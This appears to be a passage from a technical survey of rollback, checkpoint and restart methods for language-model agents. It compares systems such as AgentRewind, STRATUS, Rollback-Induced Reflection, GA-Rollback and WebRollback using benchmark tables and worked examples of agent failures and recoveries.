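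A more direct way to escape a local optimum is to accept some setbacks deliberately. In simulated annealing, an old optimization method, the harness always accepts an improvement and accepts a loss with a probability that depends on its size:

```
P(accept) = exp(change in score / T)
```

The temperature T starts high and falls during the run, so the harness becomes less likely to accept a worse version. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) compared this method with keeping only improvements. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 to write rules for diagnosing breast cancer in one task and to tune the settings of a prediction program in another.

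Annealing, which sometimes accepts setbacks, didn't help. On the cancer task, average accuracy was 94.1% with annealing and 95.9% without it. On the other task the two methods tied, but annealing needed about twice as many tests. Li suggests that a language model proposes changes from a narrow range of conventional solutions. If that range contains only one local optimum, an agent doesn't need to accept a worse result to reach it. Better solutions may still exist outside that range. On the second task, a conventional optimizer matched the best agent's score with an unusual combination of settings that none of the agents tried.

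Li made only three runs with each method, and the tasks used short lists of rules or a dozen settings. The agent could usually change several rules or settings at once, so it had little need to pass through a bad intermediate version. But when an agent restructures a large program, the program may not work at all until the agent has finished.

For such changes, the harness can allow a limited number of repairs to a failed attempt. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), an agent looks for faster ways to calculate the stable shapes of molecules. When a promising idea fails, the agent's instructions allow up to three targeted repairs before it reassesses the idea. The limit keeps the agent from spending the rest of the run adjusting one idea. In the billing example, three edits would be just enough to remove both unnecessary lines and correct the fee.

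## What changed when agents could return to an earlier state

In August 2026, Zhuang and colleagues tested the effect of rollback by giving the same model the same tasks with and without AgentRewind, a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its own run. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 62.2% without it. Most or all of this gain disappeared when a rewind restored only the files or only the context. In some other experiments, agents did as well or better by starting over.

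### What AgentRewind saves and restores

AgentRewind logs every model call and tool call, and saves the state of the working folder each time. It keeps these copies in a Git repository outside the folder, so they don't get mixed up with the agent's own use of Git. Each checkpoint pairs the context the model received at one call with the files as they were just before that call.

The agent has two tools for going back. One lists up to 80 checkpoints, with information about the tool calls between them. The other returns the agent to the checkpoint it chooses, with a note to carry back. The instructions suggest considering a rewind when the same check keeps failing, before making more small edits. The agent doesn't have to follow this advice, and it can rewind any number of times.

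A rewind takes four steps:

1. AgentRewind stops the agent and saves the note and the chosen checkpoint.
2. It starts a new process and rebuilds the context from the log. It reuses the recorded model responses and tool results, so it doesn't pay for those calls again or repeat the actions.
3. It restores the files by deleting any created since the checkpoint, reversing changes and bringing back deleted ones.
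4. It adds the notes from all rewinds so far to the context and calls the model, which continues from there.

The agent now has no record of the failed attempt except its notes, although any effects outside the working folder remain.

### A benchmark with permanent mistakes

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, which they built by rewriting tasks from five existing benchmarks. It has 82 tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in a fixed order. The agent never sees this checklist. After each submission, it receives a description of the first requirement it failed and can try again. The run ends when the work passes every check or when five submissions in a row fail the same check.

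In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's Git history and recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work exists only in commits that no branch points to. Removing every trace of the passwords involves purging such commits, so the agent must recover the work first or it will be permanently lost.

A language-model agent wrote the tasks and the checks. Each task had to pass three automatic tests to enter the benchmark: the reference solution had to satisfy every requirement, a solution that performed steps in the wrong order had to fail, and the untouched starting files had to fail. The reference solutions are scripts that never undo or retry anything, so none of the tasks requires rollback. Across seven models, at least 70 of the 82 tasks had one or more successes without rollback.

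The benchmark still favors agents that can go back, because the researchers chose tasks that rely on operations the tools performing them can't reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting a column from a database. They point out that these operations are routine in engineering and that they added no artificial traps, but a checkpoint helps more where a wrong step does permanent damage.

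### Repair, restart or rewind

Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies. In the first, the agent repaired rejected work in place. The second added a small model that reviewed every action beforehand and blocked those it classified as unsafe. In the third, the harness sent the agent back to the beginning after each rejection, with notes on all the failures so far. In the fourth, AgentRewind, the agent could choose between repairing its work and returning to an earlier state. The table shows the average share of tasks completed over three runs.

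| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Repair in place, with risky actions blocked | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Repair or rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind also raised GPT-5.4's success rate in two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% in one and from 67.1% to 82.9% in the other.

With GPT-5.4, restarting raised the success rate by 15.8 points over repairing in place, and rewinding raised it by another 9.8. On these tasks, removing the damage therefore seems to have mattered more than keeping the work done before it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference in success rate between rewinding and restarting could be due to chance.

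The restart strategy was also unusually strict because it discarded all the work after each rejection, even when the work needed only a small correction. A program compiled the restart strategy's notes from the checker's feedback, whereas agents using AgentRewind wrote their own. An agent that could choose between repairing and restarting might have closed part of the gap.

Blocking risky actions nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. This result is a poor test of prevention in general, because the reviewing model had only 4 billion parameters and the harness also blocked an action whenever the reviewer gave no usable answer.

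The strategies ranked differently on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. Agents that could rewind completed 83.1% of them, agents that repaired in place 78.7%, and agents that restarted 70.8%. Rewinding beat repairing by about four tasks, a much smaller lead than on MettleBench. Restarting may have done badly because rejected work in these tasks more often needed correction than a fresh start. The gain on MettleBench is therefore probably larger than most agents would get in ordinary work.

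### Six overwritten files

In a task that Zhuang and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a Python library that reads FITS, a format for astronomical images. It also had to catalog a collection of images. Six of these were deliberately malformed to test whether the library rejected bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

Without rollback, the agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program with the wrong setting. The program then overwrote the six unreadable files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. The run met 9 of the 10 requirements.

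Restarting restored the six original files every time, but it also discarded the finished repairs. The agent started over 26 times. In some attempts it failed to preserve the six files, and in others it forgot a changelog entry or left a required record incomplete. The last attempt met 8 requirements.

With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the catalog program and met 8 of the 10 requirements. It then went back to the checkpoint just before it had run the program, which restored the original files and kept the repaired library. The agent's note described what the wrong setting had done. The agent ran the program again with the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

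Rollback suits this mistake unusually well because the agent couldn't recreate the lost files by editing, and a short note was enough to stop it from overwriting them again. If the agent had instead misunderstood what the catalog was for, its note might have contained the same misunderstanding.

### Fifty failed runs, tried again

Agents with and without rollback may fail at different points, so Zhuang and colleagues also compared them starting from the same failures. They took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had repaired its work in place until it failed the same check five times in a row, and made two copies of each run with the same files and history. They told both agents about the repeated failure and asked for a different approach, but let only one return to an earlier state.

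The agent that could rewind completed 15 of the 50 tasks, and the agent that could only repair completed 4. Even if the two never succeeded from the same starting point, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that being able to go back helps, because the two agents otherwise had the same information. The comparison applies to agents already stuck, and 70% of them stayed stuck even with rollback.

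Zhuang and colleagues also divided the tasks into three groups by the length of the runs without rollback. AgentRewind's lead over the next-best strategy was modest in the shortest group and much larger in the other two. A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and more good work to preserve. But runs also became longer when the agent kept failing, because each continued until the fifth failure at one check, so the groups partly reflect how much trouble the agent had without rollback.

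Longer runs probably don't explain the gains from rewinding. No run had a step limit, so agents that could rewind might have done better simply because they worked for longer, but the gains were similar when the researchers compared the strategies after 1,000 model and tool calls. The number of calls is only a rough measure of token use, though, because a call with a long history uses more tokens than one made just after a rewind.

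A more important limit is that every agent in the benchmark received feedback on when it had failed and what was wrong. In the earlier model of edits that gain or lose points, this corresponds to an evaluator that catches all the bad work an agent submits. Most people who use agents don't have a hidden checklist for each task. If an agent can't tell that its catalog program has overwritten six files, it has no reason to return to an earlier state.

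### Restoring only half

Research on debugging did not settle whether a fresh start helps by removing the bad code or the bad history. Zhuang and colleagues came closer to an answer by disabling one part of AgentRewind at a time. The last column shows how far agents got through the checklist, on average, before the first unmet requirement.

| What a rewind restored | Tasks completed | Average progress |
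|---|---|---|
| Files and context, with a note | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Files and context, without a note | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Nothing; the agent never went back | 62.2% | 81.4% |

Two of the three incomplete versions completed fewer tasks than agents that never went back, and all three made less progress on average. An agent with a faulty undo command can therefore perform worse than an agent without one.

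Restoring the agent's context but not the files did the most harm. In the astronomy task, the agent would return to the point before it ran the catalog program, with a warning about the wrong setting. The program would already have overwritten the six files, but the agent's history would still describe them as intact. An agent that never goes back would at least have a record of overwriting them.

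An agent that returns to an earlier state without a note loses the checker's feedback along with the rest of the failed attempt, so nothing prompts it to act differently. The researchers had also set the model to choose its most probable output each time. With more randomness, leaving out the note might have done less damage.

Agents that restored the files but kept their whole history completed about three more tasks than agents that never went back. That difference could easily be chance, because three runs of the same task with the same model and strategy had differing results in a quarter of cases. Anthropic's file checkpointing for developers also restores the files but keeps the history.

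We can't tell from these figures how much of the original harm came from the files and how much from the context. Restoring only one removes some of the damage but makes the files and context contradict each other, and Guo and colleagues argue that an agent can't safely roll back on its own under those conditions. Restoring the context as well as the files added 21.9 points. That gain may have come partly from removing the contradiction and partly from reducing self-conditioning.

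Files left over from a failed attempt can do harm even without a misleading history. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 198 sets of files from failed attempts that an earlier agent had submitted as finished. The models received the original request but no history and no hint that anything was wrong. On DeepSWE, the set of longer programming tasks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from clean files.

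These models had less left to do than models starting from nothing. Half of the inherited DeepSWE attempts already passed at least 98.4% of the tests. But the models tended to accept the work they found instead of comparing it with the request. Depending on the model, 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The same models passed most of those tests when they began with clean files. The MettleBench agents had a note and a checker to warn them, so they had less reason to trust leftover work.

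Removing misleading history also seems to work better than asking a model to ignore it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines conversations in which earlier turns pressured a model to accept something false. Deleting those turns restored the model's normal behavior in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, and replacing them with a neutral summary did so in 11. Having the model check itself worked in only 3, and a retraction by the user in 2. The results support AgentRewind's approach of replacing a failed attempt with a short note, although the experiment didn't involve agents editing files.

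### When starting over is as good or better

Unlike a restart, rollback can preserve a mistake that nobody has noticed. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, compared the two using Claude Haiku 4.5 on five command-line tasks, with five runs per task and a million tokens per run. One method made three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, then restored up to two saved snapshots of the whole machine and started a new agent from each. The fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for the snapshot method.

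The snapshots restored the machine but not the previous agent's context, so each new agent had to work out what the previous one had been doing. One of these agents used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. The harness also chose snapshots by simple signs of activity, such as edited files. Some snapshots contained a plausible but wrong solution, which the new agent often kept and edited around. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the experiment used, so this result goes against the company's commercial interest.

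Snapshots did much better when important progress lay outside the project's files. Graviet and Shah designed another task around a database that Git didn't track, and gave each agent 200,000 tokens. Agents that started from a snapshot succeeded in four of five runs and used 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. Agents that started from scratch failed all five times, as did agents that received only the saved code changes. In the one failed snapshot run, the database was in place, but the agent declared the task finished without applying a remaining update.

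Rollback compares better with a fresh start when it restores the agent's context too. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, took 223 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They returned the agent to a point shortly before its first edit to the source code, with the files and history of its investigation restored. They also gave it a repair plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The agent then fixed 79 of the bugs. When it started fresh with the same plans, it fixed 81, but this cost more because it made twice as many model calls and used 22% more tokens.

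Most of the improvement came from the plans. When the agent returned to the same point without a plan, it fixed only 9 of the bugs, and plans from its own model raised this only to 12. The agent always chose its most probable output and received no information about the tests it had failed, so it was likely to repeat its earlier attempt. GPT-5.4 recovered from 30% of its failures on MettleBench without help from another model, but it knew which check it had failed. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that rollback helps only when the agent has new information for its next attempt.

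Going back can also spoil work that was fine. Patel and colleagues returned the agent to the same kind of checkpoint in 178 runs that had originally succeeded. When it continued without a plan, 10 of those runs failed. An agent that rewinds after a false alarm therefore risks losing a correct solution and not finding it again.

Restarting wastes the most time when early steps are slow and already correct, as often happens when an agent installs software. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was preparing a computer to run a project called DataHub. It installed some basic packages correctly, then chose a version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, that didn't work with the project's web interface. The error didn't appear until seven commands later. Undoing the latest command would have left the wrong version in place, and restarting would have discarded the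 basic packages.

HerAgent divides the installation into stages and saves a checkpoint after each one that passes a check. It can go back to the stage that installed Node and keep everything before it. In the comparisons where it gained the most, it raised the success rate from 52.0% to 85.0%. HerAgent also differs from earlier systems in how it plans and tests an installation, so rollback may account for only part of the gain. In one earlier tool, which saved a snapshot for every command, rollback improved the results by only 3.1%.

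### Undo in a failing cloud service

A failed repair is riskier in a cloud service, because it can make an existing outage worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that detect faults in such services, diagnose them and try to repair them. One agent can run up to 20 commands in an attempt. The system then compares the severity of the problem before and after:

```
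severity = w1 × (number of alerts)
         + w2 × (number of broken service guarantees)
         + w3 × (number of unhealthy machines)
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. If severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

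STRATUS allows the service to get worse during an attempt as long as it isn't worse at the end. In one of the researchers' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. STRATUS keeps that change. Installing a bad update raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state. A rule that judged each command separately would have blocked the first repair halfway through.

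Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated faults. They compared it with a version that retried without undoing the failed attempt and with one that tried only once.

| Version | AIOpsLab: solved, of 13 | AIOpsLab: average cost | ITBench: solved, of 18 | ITBench: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 | $0.88 | 9 | $6.11 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | $0.93 | 9 | $5.13 |
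| One attempt | 2 | $0.16 | 2 | $0.72 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying solved only one extra problem unless STRATUS undid the failed attempt first. Undo also shortened the average run from about 20 minutes to 14. The benchmark is small, however, and the full system's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 33% when the researchers made GPT-4o's output more random.

On ITBench, retrying made a large difference, but undo made none. STRATUS could clear the fault in eight of the problems by restarting the affected parts of the service, though a restart might not fix a real fault. Many of its mistakes, such as entering the name of a nonexistent software image, were also easy to repair on the next attempt. A new attempt could therefore succeed without a clean starting point. Chen and colleagues warn that the version without undo may have left problems that the benchmark wouldn't have counted because they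 triggered no alert.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at cleaning up after a failed repair. But cloud repair remains difficult. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark with overlapping faults and misleading alerts, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time, especially as the workload grew. Undoing and retrying a repair several times could delay it further, even if the result was eventually better.

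## Deciding when to go back and how far

STRATUS detected failed repairs by counting alerts and unhealthy machines, and it always went back to the start of the attempt. Few tasks can be checked with such a count. An agent that edits a program or searches a website usually has to judge for itself whether something has gone wrong, and it may then have dozens of checkpoints to choose from.

An agent that rolls back has to decide when to abandon the current attempt, which checkpoint to restore, and which lessons to keep. In the billing example, the best time to stop was right after edit 3, and the best checkpoint was s_2. The useful lesson was that the prices were already in dollars. A note that edit 3 had failed would be true but wouldn't explain what to do differently, and a warning never to divide a total could cause errors in later tasks, such as splitting a bill.

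### A rollback tool that only makes requests

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* presents Rollback-Induced Reflection, a system from September 2026 that uses separate steps to decide when to go back and how far. The same language model acts, reviews and chooses a checkpoint, with different instructions for each task.

The agent has a `Rollback` tool with a single field for its reason. Calling the tool only starts a review, in which the model reads the task, the history and the notes from earlier attempts, then decides whether the agent should continue or go back. If the reviewer refuses, the harness sends the agent an explanation. If the agent has done nothing since its last rollback, the harness rejects the call without a review, because going back would only reproduce the same state.

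The researchers designed the tool this way so that the agent wouldn't immediately lose its work when it had doubts. Patel and colleagues had already found that an unnecessary rollback can turn a success into a failure. But a reviewer can also refuse a sensible request. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, one agent had to put a battery in a box in another room. It went to the box without picking up the battery, found that its commands didn't work, and asked to go back. The reviewer refused. The agent then put a painting in the box and asked again nine steps later. The reviewer agreed, and the agent returned to the room where the battery was and completed the task.

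An agent that doesn't realize it is stuck won't ask for help, so the system also runs reviews on a schedule. If the reviewer lets the agent continue, it rates the urgency of the next review, ρ, from 0 to 1. The harness uses this rating to set the number of steps until then:

```
steps until next review = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)
```

By default, the next review comes after 4 to 8 steps, with 4 for the most urgent rating and 8 for the least urgent.

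The reviewer is instructed to prefer continuing over rolling back. If an action has no effect, the agent may only need to do something else first, such as opening a cabinet, and it should have a chance to try that. The reviewer should order a rollback if the agent keeps repeating actions without learning anything, returns to places it has already searched, or follows a plan that can't work. A false belief isn't a good enough reason to roll back, because restoring an earlier state wouldn't correct it.

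Once the reviewer approves a rollback, the model picks a short stretch of the history that probably contains the cause. It then compares the checkpoints in that stretch and tries to choose the latest one that is free of the problem:

```
r* = max { i : l ≤ i ≤ u, and restoring checkpoint i removes the problem }
```

Here l and u are the first and last checkpoints in the stretch. In the billing example, s_0, s_1 and s_2 are all free of the mistaken division, so the rule selects s_2, which keeps the most good work.

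The model updates its notes before the harness restores the checkpoint. The notes have four parts.

| Part | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task objective | What the user wants | It stays the same |
| Environment model | Facts, options the agent has ruled out, and what each action requires | Each review can add to it |
| Attempt history | Results that earlier attempts reached, and how | Each rollback can add to it |
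| Failure analysis | Why the latest attempt failed | Each rollback replaces it |

The notes leave out the agent's current situation because a rollback changes it. They must include the conditions under which an action failed, and they can't include sweeping claims, such as saying that an object doesn't exist anywhere.

In one household task, an agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. A rollback returned the agent to the point before it picked up the spray bottle. Its notes still listed the contents of the three cabinets it had searched, so it tried the countertop next and found the soap bottle. The misplaced spray bottle probably wouldn't have kept the agent from finding the soap, so the notes may have helped more than restoring the room did.

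### What rollback and notes each contributed

The researchers tested the two halves of the system separately on 271 ScienceWorld tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.89% | None |
| Reviews and notes, without rollback | 70.48% | None |
| Rollback, without seeing the notes | 69.37% | 1.30 |
| Rollback and notes | 76.75% | 0.92 |

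Notes alone added about seven completed tasks and rollback alone about four, and either gain could easily be due to chance. Using both added 24. AgentRewind's results also showed that both were needed.

The pattern was similar with Qwen3.8-27B, which completed 70.11% of the tasks with no recovery method, 75.64% with notes, 74.17% with rollback and 79.70% with both. The smaller Qwen3-14B completed 35.42% with rollback alone and 36.67% with both, so the notes added little.

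The choice of checkpoint also mattered. When Qwen3.8-27B always restarted from the beginning, it completed 71.59% of the tasks, even though it kept its notes. When it chose a checkpoint in one stage instead of two, it completed 71.96%. Both results were worse than when it had notes and never went back. Restarting also raised the average number of steps from 31.7 to 49.1. Qwen3-14B did slightly better with either kind of rollback than with none, so a crude choice of checkpoint doesn't always do harm.

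The results on timing suggest that frequent intervention can hurt performance. One version of the system combined the agent's requests with reviews at fixed intervals. With DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 7.79 reviews and 1.17 rollbacks per task, compared with 7.08 and 0.92 for the full system, but completed only 69.00% of the tasks, barely more than the agent with no recovery method.

However, this version's runs were also longer. Both systems averaged one review every six steps, so the fixed schedule didn't make reviews more frequent. A run that is going badly lasts longer and so includes more reviews, whether or not the reviews are causing the trouble. The flexible schedule did better with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and about the same with Qwen3-14B. This suggests the timing of a review matters, but it doesn't show that fewer reviews would be better.

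### Wrong lessons survive a rollback

A rollback can restore a good state and still fail because the notes are wrong. In another household task, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel first. It could hold only one object, so it couldn't pick up the cloth, and the simulation returned "Nothing happens," as it did for every impossible action. The reviewer blamed the cloth instead of the towel in the agent's hand, and the notes then listed the cloth as something the agent couldn't use.

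The first rollbacks left the towel in the agent's hand, partly because the model treated holding it as progress. The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start empty-handed, but the agent picked up the towel again. Six of the nine rollbacks went to the same checkpoint. The model was supposed to prefer checkpoints it had restored less often, but it once described a restore count of one as lower than a count of zero.

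Another agent had to follow a recipe to make red paper by mixing paper and red paint. It read the recipe 13 times and rolled back 14 times, but never tried the `mix` command. Because an early attempt to pick up the paper had failed, the advice in its notes was repeatedly to search for the correct name or method, and it tried 39 times to interact with the paper using different names and verbs. Most of the checkpoints were reasonable, but the notes never contained any new suggestions.

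The researchers chose these two runs for their repeated rollbacks and raised the step limit to see what would happen, so the runs don't show how often notes go wrong. They do show that instructions about careful notes are hard to follow when the model has misunderstood the failure. A note that the agent couldn't take the cloth while holding a towel would have been more useful than the conclusion that the cloth was unusable.

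### A rollback system that helped, then hurt

An earlier system called GA-Rollback improved agents in its developers' tests but made one of them much worse in a later comparison. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, paired each agent with an assistant that examines its actions and their results. When the assistant finds a mistake, it names the wrong actions and explains the problem. The harness then resets the environment, replays the actions before the earliest mistake, and gives the agent the explanation. If the earliest mistake is too far back, the harness goes back only a set number of steps. The agent and the assistant use the same model.

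Several rules limit how much the assistant can interfere. In household tasks, it has to wait until the agent has taken six steps, because the agent often needs to explore before it can make progress. It can trigger at most six rollbacks per task. The harness also ignores the assistant's feedback if its confidence score is below 0.93. The score is the average probability the model assigned to each of the m tokens, or pieces of text, in the feedback:

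```
confidence = (P(token 1) + P(token 2) + ... + P(token m)) / m
```

This measures how predictable the wording was, so a fluent but mistaken complaint can still trigger a rollback.

Li and colleagues tested GA-Rollback on arithmetic puzzles, household tasks and a simulated online shop. The table shows average success rates for three kinds of agents, with and without GA-Rollback.

| Agent | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM4 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
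|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without writing out its reasoning | 21.5% | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| The same, with GA-Rollback | 25.7% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Reasons before acting | 16.6% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| The same, with GA-Rollback | 16.9% | 33.6% | 42.3% |
| Acts without reasoning, then restarts once with notes if it fails | 27.6% | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| The same, with GA-Rollback | 30.0% | 45.6% | 53.8% |

GA-Rollback added 4 to 10 points for agents that acted without written reasoning, but at most one point for agents that reasoned first. Li and colleagues noticed that an agent's reasoning could conflict with that of GA-Rollback's assistant. Restarting once with notes did about as well as GA-Rollback, and combining the two did best.

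Rollback-Induced Reflection later tested GA-Rollback with newer models on ScienceWorld, household tasks and GAIA, a test of general assistants. The plain agent in these tests reasoned before acting.

| Model | Plain agent, all three | GA-Rollback, all three | Plain agent, ScienceWorld | GA-Rollback, ScienceWorld | GA-Rollback's rollbacks per ScienceWorld task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 40.99% | 31.37% | 26.94% | 2.9 |
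| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 47.72% | 67.89% | 53.51% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 69.97% | 70.11% | 72.32% | 3.1 |

GA-Rollback's drop from 62.86% to 47.72% with DeepSeek-V3 is by far the largest difference. Going back too often may explain it. GA-Rollback averaged about three rollbacks per ScienceWorld task, while Rollback-Induced Reflection averaged about one. Each unnecessary rollback discards good work and uses up steps redoing it. But GA-Rollback went back slightly more often with Qwen3.8-27B and still did better than the plain agent.

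The result on household tasks is even harder to explain this way. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback lowered the success rate there from 85.82% to 62.69%, although it averaged only 0.224 rollbacks per task. Even if every rollback had turned a different success into a failure, the loss would have been 22.4 points, less than the actual 23.1. Something else in the setup must have contributed, perhaps the way GA-Rollback prompts the agent.

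False alarms may still explain some of the losses, because they make up a larger share of alarms when the agent is usually right. Suppose an assistant catches 80% of failing attempts and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. About one alarm in ten is false if 70% of attempts are failing, but more than half are false if only 15% are failing. An assistant that helps a weak agent could therefore harm a strong one, even if its error rates stay the same. The break-even condition for a fallible evaluator involves the same trade-off.

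The confidence filter could also have worked less well with the newer models. Li and colleagues chose the 0.93 threshold after experiments with GLM4 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, and another model may assign consistently higher or lower probabilities to its own text. The later comparison also came from the developers of a competing system, who followed the official settings where they could but had probably spent more time tuning their own method.

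Agents had only 24 steps per run on GAIA, so a few failed tries could use up most of a run. With Qwen3.8-27B, an agent that restarted once with notes completed 52.63% of the GAIA tasks, while Rollback-Induced Reflection completed 50.66%. The researchers partly blame the step limit, which left the Rollback-Induced Reflection agent little time to benefit from going back. The restarting agent also had the advantage of 24 steps in each of its two attempts.

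### Going back on the web and on a phone

Rollback produced smaller but more consistent gains on live websites. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) built WebRollback. A critic judges each new page and decides whether the agent should continue or go back. If it should go back, another component can choose any page in the agent's current history. The harness then loads that page's address and removes everything after it from the history.

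The researchers compared this with an agent that had a command to go back one page but mostly moved forward. The table shows the share of tasks completed on two benchmarks, averaged over three runs. The two smaller models had extra training on examples from Qwen2.5 72B.

| Model | Mind2Web-Live: forward | Mind2Web-Live: rollback | WebVoyager: forward | WebVoyager: rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
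| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9% | 24.1% | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.5% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 21.7% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 20.8% | 28.8% | 33.8% |

Rollback did better in all eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 7.4 points. Some of the differences were smaller than the usual variation between runs, but rollback would be unlikely to do better every time by chance. The forward-moving agent could already go back one page, so the gain came from the critic, from being able to go back further, or from both.

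Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that scored each page and moved to the one that looked most promising. It switched pages more often than WebRollback (8.1 versus 5.0 times per task with Llama 3.3 70B on Mind2Web-Live) and completed fewer tasks in every comparison. They explain that a page on the way to the right answer may not look promising, so the agent leaves it too soon. This is better evidence than the ScienceWorld results that an agent can go back too readily, though this agent and WebRollback also differed in how they chose pages.

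Rollback helps only when the agent has enough steps. In a smaller test with 100 tasks, the strategies did about equally well with a limit of eight steps, but the agents that could go back improved faster when given more. A wrong turn followed by a rollback uses at least one action without bringing the agent closer to its goal, so a short run leaves little time to make up for it.

An agent can also check every action and correct a mistake before building on it. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to apps with a graphical interface. In one example, the agent had to find a route to a nearby restaurant in a map app but opened a list of saved addresses. Its error detector flagged the wrong page, a recovery component replaced the click with a search for nearby restaurants, and the agent then found the route.

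This makes it easy to decide how far to go back, because the mistake is always in the latest action. The example is favorable, though, since the wrong page was easy to recognize. In the billing function, a checker could have seen that edit 3 ran without an error and still missed that it treated dollars as cents.

### How often coding agents go back

Coding agents usually have some way to restore earlier work, and some models use it regularly. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, analyzed about 154,000 runs by 38 models in one harness. For three coding benchmarks, they reconstructed the files after each edit and compared them with fixes that had passed the tests. The distance from the nearest known fix is:

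```
D = 1 − (changed lines that match the fix) / (all changed lines in the fix)
```

D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced the fix. The researchers count an edit as backtracking if it increases D. This includes more than undoing earlier edits, because replacing a correct line with a wrong one also increases D. A sensible change can also count as backtracking if the agent is moving toward a fix that no earlier run had found.

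The researchers separately counted explicit reverts, meaning uses of the editor's undo command or Git commands that restore files. They excluded cases where an agent briefly set its changes aside for a test and then brought them back. The table shows their results on SWE-bench Verified. Its backtracking figures cover only successful runs.

| Model | Edits that moved away from the fix | Reverts per 100 edits | Tasks solved |
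|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | Close to 0 | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% | 6.1 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 8.7 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 14.0 | 80.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted about once for every seven edits and GPT-5.4 almost never did, yet they solved nearly the same number of tasks. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark without going back. One reason is that the fixes are short. The agent wrote the whole patch in one edit in about 70% of Opus 4.6's runs and 77% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so there was often nothing to undo.

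Backtracking made up a smaller share of edits on DeepSWE, where the tasks are longer, ranging from 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. The share of runs that included backtracking wasn't necessarily smaller, because at a rate of 2%, a run with 50 edits that changed the distance would include one backtracking edit on average.

Agents sometimes revert for reasons other than repairing a mistake. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug in an astronomy library with its first edit, then used Git to restore the original file for comparison. This delayed the solution, but while testing the old version, the agent found an unrelated bug in the same file. It fixed that bug, put its first fix back and passed the benchmark's tests.

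In another run, Gemini 3 Flash's first edit to the web framework Django exactly matched a fix that had passed the tests in 22 other runs. The agent later replaced it with a more complicated check, revised that check three times, and failed the task. Restoring the first version would have solved the task, but the agent would have had to realize that it was better. The backtracking figures don't measure how often agents discard working fixes like this, because they leave out failed runs.

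These comparisons also can't show whether an undo command encourages agents to go back. The editor for Claude, Gemini and Qwen models had an `undo_edit` command. The patching tool for GPT models could only update, add or delete files, though they could still have used Git to undo edits. GPT models might revert less because of their training, because they lack the command, or because they make fewer edits that need undoing. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same model with and without `undo_edit`.

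### Who controls the undo command

The systems covered so far divide control over undo in different ways.

| System | Who decides to go back | Who chooses the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The acting agent | The acting agent |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | A reviewer, on a schedule or when the agent asks | A separate selection step |
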